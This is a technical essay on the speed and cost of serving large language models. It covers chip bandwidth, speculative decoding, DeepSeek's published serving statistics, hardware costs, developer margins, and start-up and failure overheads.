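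In 2025 the full model gave maximum speeds on H100s of 189 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B, 122 for Llama 3.1 405B and 215 for DeepSeek-V3, all with 8-bit weights. These figures assume that each group of chips serves a single copy and that a smaller model drafts tokens for it. DeepSeek-V3 has the most weights but is the fastest because it uses only a small share of them for each token. In a related comparison, the H100's top speed for Llama 3 70B was only 45% higher than that of the V100, a chip two generations older.

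### Speeds measured in 2026

Newer measurements exceed Erdil's maximum speeds, mostly because of better software and newer chips. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis published results for GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights. With 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the fastest conventional setup reached 181 tokens per second on a GB300 rack. A program called TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on one server with eight B200 chips, and 494 when the input was 1,000 tokens long.

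Even 494 tokens per second is far below what the memory bandwidth allows. The server's eight chips can together read 64 terabytes per second, and GLM-5 uses about 42 gigabytes of 8-bit weights for each token, so bandwidth alone would permit about 1,500 tokens per second without drafting. Much of the difference comes from delays, because conventional software runs the model as thousands of small programs, each of which has to start, wait for others and write its results to memory. TileRT instead compiles the whole decoding process into one program that keeps running.

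TileRT served only one copy per server when SemiAnalysis tested it, and engineers must adapt it to each new model. It processed 160 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output. A GB300 setup running 12 copies at 154 tokens per second each processed about 240 per chip. TileRT's copy was 2.2 times as fast as each GB300 copy, but TileRT processed a third fewer tokens per chip.

### Drafting several tokens at once

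The fast Cerebras service described earlier used speculative decoding, which gets more than one token from each pass of the large model. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens one after another.
2. The large model processes all the drafts in one pass and computes the probability it would have given each of them.
3. The software goes through the drafts in order. It always accepts a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the small model did. Otherwise it accepts the token with a probability equal to the ratio of the two models' probabilities.
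4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and all later drafts, and picks a replacement in a way that corrects for the small model's errors.

After the corrections, each possible text is as likely as it would be if the large model wrote alone. A poor drafter therefore slows generation but doesn't make the text worse.

Suppose the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. The step always yields a first token, either the draft or its replacement. It yields a second only if the first draft passed, a third only if the first two passed, and so on:

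**1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95 tokens per step**

With eight drafts, the average is 4.2 tokens per checking pass, and no number of drafts can raise it above five. These figures follow Erdil's way of counting, which leaves out a token that software can add when all the drafts pass. The checking pass already gives the probabilities for that token, which comes right after the last draft. Including it raises the average for four drafts to 3.4.

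Drafting takes time too. If a pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as one of the large model, drafting four tokens and checking them takes 1.4 times as long as an ordinary step. By Erdil's count this produces 2.95 tokens on average, so the copy writes 2.1 times as fast. Drafting seven tokens would be best, at 2.3 times the ordinary speed, while drafting twenty would lower that to 1.6 times because most of the later drafts are discarded. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70% to 90% between Llama models of different sizes. At an 80% rate, Erdil's full model predicts that Llama 3 70B would run 66% faster at the same cost per token, and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

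These gains depend on idle arithmetic units. With a full batch, the chip has none, and it must process four drafts to get 2.95 tokens. Throughput would then fall by about a quarter even if drafting took no time.

*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) points out a further problem for mixture-of-experts models. Different drafts may need different experts, so the chip has to read more weights to check them. In the earlier example of a model that uses 1/32 of its expert weights per token, a lone copy reads 3.1% of them in an ordinary step but 11.9% when it checks four drafts. It therefore reads 3.8 times as much to produce 2.95 tokens. The copy may still write faster, because it goes through the communication delays once per step instead of once per token. In larger batches the chip reads nearly all the experts anyway, so the extra reading disappears.

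Many recent models include drafting components that developers train with the rest of the model. Patel and colleagues found that this feature cut the cost of running DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens in one setup. Such a large saving is possible because copies that produce several tokens per step can reach a given speed in a larger, slower batch.

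### The AI 2027 calculation

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, applies the choice to a hypothetical fleet of AI researchers. It has 1,000 chips of a kind that Dean expected a leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each has 17.8 terabytes of memory and reads 720 terabytes per second, 200 times as fast as an H100. The model has 10 trillion weights, which fill 5 terabytes at 4 bits each. Dean compares two ways of using the chips:

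| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per set of weights | 440 | 10 |
| Data read per step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Copies on all 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

The fast copies write 30 times as fast, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so the fleet loses 93% of its throughput.

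Arrangements between these extremes can lose much less throughput. Dean expected 4,000 such chips to run about 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027. His memory figures allow this if four chips share each set of weights. Each copy then runs five times as fast as in the slow arrangement, while throughput per chip falls by only 13%. Caches make up most of the data the chips read, so sharing the weights among more chips lowers throughput per chip only slightly until the batch becomes small.

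The figure of 440,000 slow copies assumes that each copy's cache is compressed tenfold, which Dean doesn't spell out. The model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide, so an uncompressed 4-bit cache for 20,000 tokens would take 2 × 250 × 50,000 × 0.5 × 20,000 bytes, or 250 gigabytes. Dean sets aside 11 terabytes per chip for 440 caches, or 25 gigabytes each. Without the compression, the fleet would have room for only 44,000 copies.

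Dean's guess of tenfold compression was reasonable, since sharing keys and values already saves a factor of eight in Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek's later designs save far more. His context length is harder to defend, because the median input is 140,000 tokens in SemiAnalysis' newer benchmark, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents. At that length and with tenfold compression, the fleet could hold about 62,000 copies.

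Dean also counts only the time spent reading memory. The slow copies need 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second from each chip. Dean rates the chip at 100 H100-equivalents, or 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If its arithmetic rate doubles each time the precision halves, its peak on 4-bit numbers is 4 × 10¹⁷, and the slow copies would use all of it. If the chip sustained 70% of that peak, as Erdil assumes for the H100, each copy would write about 31 tokens per second instead of 45.

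The gap is larger for the fast arrangement, because Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay. With 250 layers and one microsecond per hop, Erdil's simple formula gives more than 4 milliseconds of communication per token, and a speed of about 200 tokens per second. Speculative decoding could perhaps triple that speed. Reaching 1,350 tokens per second would also require much faster connections than the H100's.

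### What speed costs on different hardware

InferenceX makes it possible to compare real systems at the same speed per copy. The costs below are for DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit weights, 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. They come from two comparisons by SemiAnalysis, one of GB300 racks and H100s and the other in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar*. Each figure is the cost per million tokens, input and output together, for a large cloud company that owns its chips:

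| Tokens per second, each copy | H100 | GB200 rack | GB300 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $0.44 | | $0.07 |
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.08 | |
| 71 | $1.16 | | $0.09 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.09 | |
| 97 | $2.11 | | $0.12 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | |

Raising the speed from 45 to 97 tokens per second makes each token 4.8 times as expensive on H100s but only 1.6 times as expensive on a GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis puts the hourly cost of a GB300 at $2.31, about twice the H100's $1.17, but at 97 tokens per second each GB300 processes 36 times as many tokens as each H100. The links within a rack are roughly ten times as fast as those between ordinary servers, so many chips can share one set of weights without long delays.

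Costs on the rack also climb steeply beyond a certain speed. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost per million tokens on GB300 racks using 4-bit weights at $0.05 at 95 tokens per second, $0.14 at 167 and $0.67 at 240. The last step raises speed by 44% and cost nearly fivefold. SemiAnalysis finds that B300 chips in ordinary servers cost 50% more per token than the rack at 95 tokens per second, but about the same at 240. A very small batch can run within one eight-chip server, where the rack's extra connections make little difference.

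These comparisons are valid only when the workloads match. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* uses 1,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, and there the H100 costs $13.92 per million tokens at 99 tokens per second. That is 49 times the GB300's cost, compared with 18 times in the table. The figure is higher partly because half of the tokens are output, instead of one in nine. If the whole cost is assigned to the output tokens, the H100 costs about $28 per million with short inputs and $19 with long ones. A shorter input should make the work easier, so the two tests probably used different software or arrangements of chips.

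Confusing cost per output token with cost per total token can cause a ninefold error. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B300 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives the same H100 costs as the table and describes them as costs per output token, but its chart labels them "total tokens". A reader who took the description literally would think the H100 produces a million output tokens for $0.44, but the full cost, including processing their input, is about $4.

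Long contexts restrict the choice further. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares systems at 200 tokens per second. With 8,000 tokens of input, DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches that speed for $1.41 per million tokens on B300s and $2.10 on GB300 racks. On recorded agent sessions, neither system reaches it. The exact limit is uncertain for some models because the sources conflict. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists the open model Kimi K3 at 220 tokens per second on such a session, on chips that SemiAnalysis' comparison puts below 200.

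### Chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory

Cerebras makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer and keeps a model's weights in memory on the processors themselves. Each processor has 44 gigabytes of this memory and can read it at 21,000 terabytes per second. An H100 has nearly twice as much memory but reads it more than 6,000 times more slowly. SemiAnalysis accepts that Cerebras can run a dense model with 70 billion weights faster than any eight-chip GPU server, whatever software the server uses.

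The Cerebras processor's main weakness is its small memory capacity. Dean put the cost of owning one at $2 million to $3 million and that of an H100 at $40,000. At those prices, the Cerebras processor provides about 90 times as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100 but less than a hundredth as much memory. It therefore suits a few fast copies much better than many copies with long contexts, because every cache uses some of the same limited memory.

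Groq's chips take the idea further, with only 230 megabytes of memory each. The 8-bit weights of Llama 3 70B would fill more than 300 of them. Erdil notes that each chip has up to 80 terabytes per second of bandwidth, 24 times as much as an H100, but that services running on Groq's chips in 2024 were generally only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based ones. This fits the formula well, since the cube root of 24 is 2.9. Demand for such speed has still been strong enough that Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology for $20 billion.

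SemiAnalysis sees flexibility as the main argument for ordinary GPUs. An operator can use software alone to switch them between fast and slow service as demand changes. A company that buys specialised chips has to guess in advance how many customers will pay for speed, and if it guesses wrong, it ends up with too few machines or with idle ones.

### When speed is worth paying for

Developers already sell the same model at different speeds. According to Patel and colleagues, Anthropic's "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 2.5 times as fast as the normal service and cost 6 to 12 times as much. They argue that it required no new hardware, because smaller batches could produce both the speed and the higher cost. That is plausible given the GB300 figures, where going from 95 to 240 tokens per second, also about a 2.5-fold increase, raises the cost 13-fold. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT for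 their own fast services.

Prices don't always follow costs so closely. In early 2026, Crusoe offered DeepSeek R1 at 36 tokens per second for $5.40 per million output tokens, while Nebius offered a 4-bit version at 167 tokens per second for $6. The Nebius version was more than four times as fast for 11% more money, though its quality may have been slightly lower.

A fast mode is worth using when the time it saves is worth more than the extra charge. Suppose the normal service generates 100 tokens per second at $15 per million tokens, and someone needs a 20,000-token answer before they can continue working. A service that is 2.5 times as fast saves them two minutes. At 6 times the price, the answer costs an extra $1.50, so the faster service is worthwhile if their time is worth more than $45 an hour. At 12 times the price, the threshold is $99 an hour. These thresholds don't depend on the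 answer's length, because the time saved and the extra cost grow in proportion to it. If the person can do something else in the meantime, or is asleep, the time saved may be worth nothing.

To make the economic model match the speeds and prices that providers offered in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed makes a token worth about eight times as much. People waiting at a screen or talking to a voice assistant may value speed this strongly, but not every buyer can, because plenty of work has no one waiting for it.

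*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (McDougall and Sankaralingam, 2026) models a market in which impatient buyers choose a fast service and patient buyers choose a cheap one with large batches. Offering both raises the seller's profit by 26% to 66% over the best single service when hardware costs are a large part of a request's value. One fast service is enough when requests are worth much more than the hardware they use and faster chips cost only a little more. The buyers are hypothetical, so the percentages illustrate how the mechanism could work and aren't a forecast of any company's profit.

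When nobody is waiting for the work, the best speed depends mostly on the number of independent tasks. If each task takes 100,000 tokens generated one after another, then at Dean's speeds a fast copy finishes one task in 74 seconds and a slow copy in 37 minutes. With 440,000 tasks, however, the slow fleet finishes them all in 37 minutes, while the fast fleet needs 440 rounds and takes nine hours. The two fleets take equally long at about 30,000 tasks. Generating training data, classifying documents and running large sets of tests usually suit slow copies, while a chain of steps that each depend on the last suits a fast one.

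## Checking the estimate against a running service

The estimates so far rest on chip specifications, simplified formulas and benchmarks with artificial traffic. Real requests vary in length, and demand rises and falls through the day. *DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview* (2025) reports figures covering all requests to DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models in the 24 hours from noon on 27 February 2025. Both models have 671 billion weights and use 37 billion of them per token. They ran on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China with slower links between chips.

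| Quantity | Figure for the day |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion, including 342 billion (56.3%) from stored prefixes |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Speed of each copy | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Average context while writing | 4,989 tokens |
| Servers in use, with eight H800s each | 226.75 on average, 278 at peak |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |

### How many copies were writing

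DeepSeek didn't count copies, but the output and the speed give their number:

**168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 21 tokens per second = about 93,000 copies**

The reported range of speeds implies that 88,000 to 97,000 copies were running at once. The service used 1,814 chips on average, so each chip ran about 51 copies, and each copy cost about 4 cents an hour. In that hour, a copy read 274,000 tokens of input and wrote about 76,000 tokens. DeepSeek didn't publish its power use, but if each chip drew 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and the cooling, a copy used about 20 watts, the same as a human brain. At the 1,400 watts per chip assumed earlier, a copy would have used 27 watts.

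Cruder methods give estimates far from this number. Counting one copy per chip gives 1,814 copies, which is too low by a factor of 51. Dividing the chips' peak arithmetic rate by the arithmetic per token gives 2.3 million, which is too high by a factor of 25.

The 93,000 includes only copies that were writing. It leaves out queued requests, copies still processing their input, and conversations in which a user was reading the last reply or an agent was waiting for another program. The number of open conversations must have been larger, perhaps much larger. The count also does not measure ability, because a copy that wrote a wrong answer counts as much as one that solved a hard problem.

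DeepSeek ran prefill and decoding on separate servers. A prefill server handled 73,700 input tokens per second, including those from stored prefixes, and a decoding server produced 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates the day's traffic needs about 95 prefill servers and 131 decoding servers, and their total matches the reported average. The figures are therefore consistent, though DeepSeek may have calculated them all from the same records. They also imply that prefill used 42% of the servers and that each decoding chip served 88 copies.

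A decoding unit had 144 chips, each holding two experts from every layer. The average load would fill about seven such units, with about 12,700 copies in each. In each layer, a token is routed to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert processed about 400 tokens per step. Few other services have enough traffic to fill batches of that size.

### Where the arithmetic capacity went

The eight chips in a decoding server can together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Generating a token with 37 billion active weights takes 74 billion operations, so the arithmetic limit is about 216,000 tokens per second. DeepSeek's 14,800 tokens per second is 7% of that limit.

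The prefill servers did better. Excluding input from stored prefixes, each processed about 32,000 tokens per second, or 15% of the limit. Erdil had expected prefill to reach at least half of the attainable rate, which would be 35% of the peak. Utilisation across the whole service was 10%, within the 5% to 30% that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI.

Published utilisation figures are hard to compare because the peak depends on the number format. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, put DeepSeek's decoding at 20% to 25% of the 16-bit peak, which is half the 8-bit peak. Even against this lower peak, their formula gives only 14% for 14,800 tokens per second.

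Their range better fits an outside reproduction. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that 96 H100s generated 22,300 tokens per second per server, or 21% of the 16-bit peak. The test used inputs of 2,000 tokens, which are easier to process than DeepSeek's average context of 4,989. The result still makes DeepSeek's figures more credible, because an outside team got even more output from similar chips.

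Low arithmetic use is normal in decoding. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) explains that, for a given workload, the share of peak arithmetic a chip uses is proportional to the share of peak memory bandwidth it uses. In one example with 64 copies on an Nvidia H20, a chip reading memory at 80% of its peak rate uses only 12% of its peak arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models make the imbalance worse. In tests in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), their expert layers kept only 28% to 34% of the processing units busy, but used more than 80% of the memory bandwidth at small batch sizes.

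DeepSeek's figures allow a rough account of its own decoding time. At 21 tokens per second, a step takes 48 milliseconds if it produces one token per copy. For its 88 copies, a decoding chip then has to do the following work:

| Work in one step | Basis | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with the weights | 74 billion operations per token at the 8-bit peak | 3 ms |
| Reading the weights | 21 GB at 3.3 TB/s | 6 ms |
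| Attention to the earlier text | 85 billion operations per token at 580 trillion per second | 13 ms |
| Exchanging data with other chips | 50 GB/s in theory, 40 GB/s in practice | 20 to 25 ms |

The 21 gigabytes follow from Yuan and Long's breakdown of the model. At 8 bits, the weights that every chip needs take up about 16 gigabytes, and two experts per layer add 5. The chip can do the arithmetic with these weights while it reads them.

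Attention takes more arithmetic than the weights do, because each of the model's 128 heads compares every new token with the whole context. The rate of 580 trillion operations per second is the best DeepSeek reports for its attention software. Reading the 88 caches takes about 9 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time as the arithmetic. The 7% utilisation figure excludes attention, which would roughly double it.

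The communication time comes from a formula in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). In each layer, a chip sends about 7,000 numbers per token to each of nine experts, at one byte per number, and receives the results at two bytes per number. Over 61 layers, this adds up to the largest item in the table. Zhao and colleagues calculate that with 64 copies per chip, communication alone would limit each copy to 67 tokens per second. The links in a GB200 rack are 18 times as fast and would raise that limit to about 1,200, although DeepSeek hadn't tested this.

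DeepSeek overlaps part of the communication with computation by splitting the batch in two and processing one half while the other half's data is in transit. With perfect overlap, a step would take about 25 milliseconds, half the observed time. With no overlap, it would take 39 to 44 milliseconds. The remaining time probably goes to uneven loads, delays in starting operations and software running below its best speed, but the published data don't separate these causes. DeepSeek may also have used speculative decoding, in which case each step took longer and handled more tokens.

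DeepSeek also usually had room to run more copies by slowing them all down, since the weights and caches took up about 52 of each chip's 80 gigabytes. But its batches were already large, and 20 to 22 tokens per second is slow compared with the leading services of 2026.

Fixed assumptions about utilisation can therefore be quite inaccurate. One of the methods tested in *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) assumes that an H100 uses 30% of its peak arithmetic in decoding. For DeepSeek's servers, this assumption would overestimate output by a factor of about 4 if the 30% refers to the 8-bit peak, or about 2 if it refers to the 16-bit peak.

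### The 545% margin

DeepSeek also calculated what it would have earned by selling all of the day's tokens at R1's prices:

| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from stored prefixes | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |

The exact total was $562,027. Subtracting the $87,072 for chips leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the chip cost. Most companies state their margin as a share of revenue, which here would be 85%.

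DeepSeek said its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 cost customers less than R1, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. DeepSeek didn't publish the actual figure, but 15.5% of the theoretical revenue would have covered the $87,072.

The same data show that prices can be far from costs. If the bill is divided between the two kinds of server, decoding cost about $0.30 per million output tokens, and prefill cost $0.14 per million input tokens that didn't come from a stored prefix. R1's output price was therefore about seven times the cost, and its input price about four times. Tokens generated for users of the free app cost the same to produce but earned nothing. An estimate of the day's bill based on list prices would have been more than six times what DeepSeek calculated.

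### What a chip-hour costs

The $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rent. An owner pays for the chips themselves, the network, electricity and staff, and also for hours in which the chips have nothing to do. Yuan and Long divide a purchase price of $350,000 for a server with eight H100s over two years of continuous use, then add electricity, which gives $2.62 per chip-hour. The table adds the other items and shows the effect of a longer life:

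| Item | Assumption | Two-year life | Four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $350,000 per server | $2.50 | $1.25 |
| Network | $4,390 per chip | $0.25 | $0.13 |
| Idle capacity | 278 servers owned, 226.75 in use | $0.62 | $0.31 |
| Electricity | 625 watts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $0.13 | $0.13 |
| Staff | $10 million a year | $0.63 | $0.63 |
| Total per chip-hour in use | | about $4.10 | about $2.40 |

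The network cost is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for DeepSeek's design. The idle-capacity cost is for a company that has to own enough servers to meet DeepSeek's peak demand. DeepSeek avoided much of that cost by letting its researchers use servers at night. The staff cost is only an illustration, based on 20 engineers at $500,000 a year each and a service of DeepSeek's size. The same team would cost about one cent per chip-hour if the service used 100,000 chips.

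The estimate depends most on how long the chips stay in use, which nobody knows in advance because newer chips can make a working one uneconomical. The purchase price may also be too high, since Yuan and Long argue for a cheaper rival to Nvidia's servers and thank executives of its maker for their help. SemiAnalysis' figure of $1.17 for a large cloud company that owns its H100s is less than half of theirs. But the table leaves out interest and the data centre building, which would raise the cost. Even at $4.10 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's day would have cost about $179,000, less than a third of the theoretical revenue.

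A small service can cost far more per token on the same chips. Yuan and Long cite a test in which one server with eight H100s ran R1 for 16 users at 17 tokens per second each. That comes to $21 per million output tokens, 80 times the $0.26 for decoding in LMSYS's 96-chip test. The single-server result now looks too pessimistic, because in SemiAnalysis' newer tests R1 on H100s cost about $4 per million output tokens, including the input, at 45 tokens per second. Even so, most of the 80-fold difference came from the number of copies, since the small server ran only two per chip.

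### What software changed in 2026

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and Shan and colleagues tracked how well various chips ran it over the following six weeks. On Nvidia's B200s, with each copy writing 50 tokens per second, throughput per megawatt rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second by 5 June. Each B200 accounts for about 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so throughput per chip rose from roughly 650 to 1,080 tokens per second. The chips and their power supply hadn't changed, so this roughly 1.7-fold gain came entirely from software.

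Other systems improved more. Throughput on B300s tripled in less than a week, after engineers combined many small expert calculations into one program and spread the experts over four chips instead of eight. Throughput on AMD's MI355X rose more than a hundredfold in about a month, but it started at a barely usable one or two tokens per second per copy. At that point, much of the software ran on slow substitute code and couldn't yet use the model's 4-bit weights. The 1.7-fold gain is a better guide to what tuning can add once a system basically works.

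Some of the new software is designed to reduce the communication delays that slowed the 2025 service by sending data for some experts while calculating with others. DeepSeek gives a theoretical speed-up of 1.92 times for the smaller version of V4. Shan and colleagues infer that a simple program must spend close to half its time on communication, which fits the estimate for DeepSeek's decoding chips.

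A fast system can also produce invalid text, which a throughput test will count unless the test checks the output. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, a program for running models, contained a component built for layers 4,096 numbers wide, while V4 Pro's layers are 7,168 wide. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that caught the mismatch, and for more than a week the software ran without crashing but produced invalid text.

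DeepSeek's service in 2025 cost $0.52 per million output tokens with prefill included, compared with the $0.156 given earlier for V4 Pro on GB300 racks. The newer system also ran a larger model, at 50 tokens per second per copy instead of 21. The comparison is rough because the tests used different input lengths and chip-hour prices, but it suggests that newer chips and software together cut the cost per output token to about a third while more than doubling the speed of each copy.

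### What closed developers have disclosed

According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also separate prefill from decoding and spread their models' experts over many chips. DeepSeek's day of operation is therefore a reasonable guide to how such services work. These companies haven't published comparable counts of tokens, copies and chips, so the best evidence about their costs is financial.

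Anthropic's 2026 IPO prospectus reports revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year and a cost of serving customers of $2.38 billion. That is a margin of 85%, up from 12% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The margin is almost the same as DeepSeek's theoretical one, but it is based on what customers actually paid. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* puts Anthropic's 2024 margin at minus 94%, meaning it spent nearly two dollars on servers for every dollar it earned.

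The margin rose from 12% to 85% because revenue grew 14-fold while serving costs grew 2.3-fold. Without token counts, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the difference came from efficiency, from higher prices or from a shift towards more profitable models, so the rise doesn't show how much less it cost to serve a token. Anthropic also says customers wanted more computing power than it had. A company in that position can keep its batches full and has little reason to cut prices.

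The 85% margin leaves out most of Anthropic's computing bill. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude cost up to another $640 million, and counting it would lower the margin to about 81%. Nearly all the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

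Training adds nothing to the cost of running one more copy of a finished model, but a company has to recover that expense from customers before the model becomes outdated. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If 50% of the research and development budget counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin for the first half of the year would fall to about 55.5%. The 50% share is arbitrary, chosen to show how sensitive the margin is. Anthropic warns that margins may shrink if new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

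## Allowing for start-up time, faults and shared errors

Multiplying the number of chips by tokens per second assumes that every chip is loaded, working and producing correct text. This assumption should cause little error if copying is as easy and parts are as reliable as Bostrom claimed. Start-up time and hardware faults reduce the output of most services by only a few percent. Errors that many copies share are harder to allow for.

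### Starting an instance

Adding a copy to an instance that is already running usually takes less than a second. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports a typical wait of 0.08 to 0.81 seconds for the first token after a request of length 1,000. When the running instances are full, the operator has to start another, and starting it accounts for more than 99% of the wait.

The minimum time needed to move the weights is their size divided by the link's speed. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second could deliver them in about 13 seconds. Real systems often move weights far more slowly than their links allow. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek V4 Pro onto four GB300 chips, each of which needed 217 gigabytes. The link to each chip could carry that in 1.2 seconds, but standard programs took 45 to 67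 seconds, even with the weights already in the server's ordinary memory, because they moved tens of thousands of blocks separately. Copying the weights from a chip that already holds them should take 0.3 seconds, but the usual software first takes 10 to 110 seconds to set up connections. Zhu and colleagues copied them in about 0.32 seconds by storing the weights as one continuous block and skipping that set-up.

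Loading the weights is often a small part of start-up time. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) timed a start of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, at 74 seconds. Loading the weights took 7 seconds, compiling the model for the chip 24, starting the serving program about 25, and measuring how much memory remained for caches 13. Much of this work gives the same result on every server. When servers shared those results and did some of the other steps in advance, start-up for models of 1 to 14 billion weights fell from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. Fetching the weights was the slowest stage on the commercial service described in *HydraServe* (2025), because they came from remote storage over a network with limited bandwidth, whereas Kim and colleagues had them on a local disk.

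Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ReviveMoE* that restarting DeepSeek-V3, a large model, on 80 Huawei chips takes 83 seconds if the compiled program is already saved. Compiling it from scratch can take up to 15 minutes. If no chips are free, the operator could wait far longer.

Start-up time affects an estimate less the longer the instance then runs. A 90-second start takes up 0.1% of the chips' time if the instance serves for a day, but 13% if it serves for ten minutes.

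Sotala estimated that producing a human worker takes two or three decades. A large instance starts in minutes and can serve thousands of copies, so duplication is about as easy as he and Bostrom expected. Someone still has to give each new copy the project's files, an account of earlier decisions, and permission to use the systems it needs. The Llama server described earlier would take about five seconds to process 100,000 tokens, but people may take much longer to write down what an experienced employee knows.

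### When a chip fails

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that a training job on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times in 54 days. Of those stops, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The job stopped unexpectedly about every three hours. At that rate, a single chip would cause one unexpected stop every 5.8 years.

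Training is this fragile because all the chips work on one set of weights. They exchange corrections to the weights after each step, and none can continue until all the corrections have arrived, so one failed chip stops the other 16,383. Meta still kept the training run doing useful work more than 90% of the time, mostly by restarting it automatically.

Later jobs have done better at moderate sizes. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of its time training. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips reached 95% to 97%, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. For 100,000 chips, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart, which leaves only 44% of the time for training.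 Restarting only the group of chips that contains the fault, while the other groups keep running, raises this to 80%. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job of that size would fail every 30 minutes, the same interval that *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites.

The instances of a service don't depend on one another in this way, so a fault normally stops only one of them. An instance can be large, because a mixture-of-experts model may occupy many chips that exchange data in every layer. One of DeepSeek's decoding units, which runs about 12,700 copies on 144 chips, would stop roughly every 15 days at Llama 3's failure rate. If it restarted in 83 seconds, it would be down less than 0.01% of the time.

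The copies need not lose their work when a chip fails, either. In Li and colleagues' system, each copy's text stays in the server's ordinary memory, and a healthy chip rebuilds the cache by rerunning prefill. The system also cuts the interruption from 83 seconds to 10 by continuing without the failed chip. If no other chip holds the same experts, the model can often work without them. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 lost little accuracy with 1 in 32 of its experts missing.

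Repairs take away more capacity than restarts do:

**share of chips out of service = hardware failures per chip per day × days to repair × chips that stop for each failure**

*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes replacing failed hardware takes three to five days. If it takes four days, then at Llama 3's failure rate 0.15% of chips are out of service at any time when only the faulty chip stops. The share is 1.2% if its eight-chip server stops too, and 11% if its whole 72-chip rack does. The rack figure is a worst case, since software can often keep the healthy chips working.

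Measurements from a university cluster give a similar result for ordinary servers. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 Nvidia chips and found that each server was available 99.5% of the time. They nevertheless project that large systems need 5% to 20% spare capacity. One reason is that some jobs need many servers at once. If failures are independent, 100 such servers are all working at once only 61% of the time. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers of a 65-billion-weight model kept four spare servers for a job on 60.

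A service made of many separate instances needs fewer spares, so taking 1% to 5% off the number of copies is a reasonable allowance for hardware faults. But failure rates varied sevenfold in one cluster of 16,000 chips, and a bad month could use up spares that would be enough in an average month.

### Chips that miscalculate without stopping

Some defective chips keep running and return wrong results. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 1 in 1,000 chips do this. Factory tests miss them, and for one type of server, testing before use caught only 12% of the defective machines.

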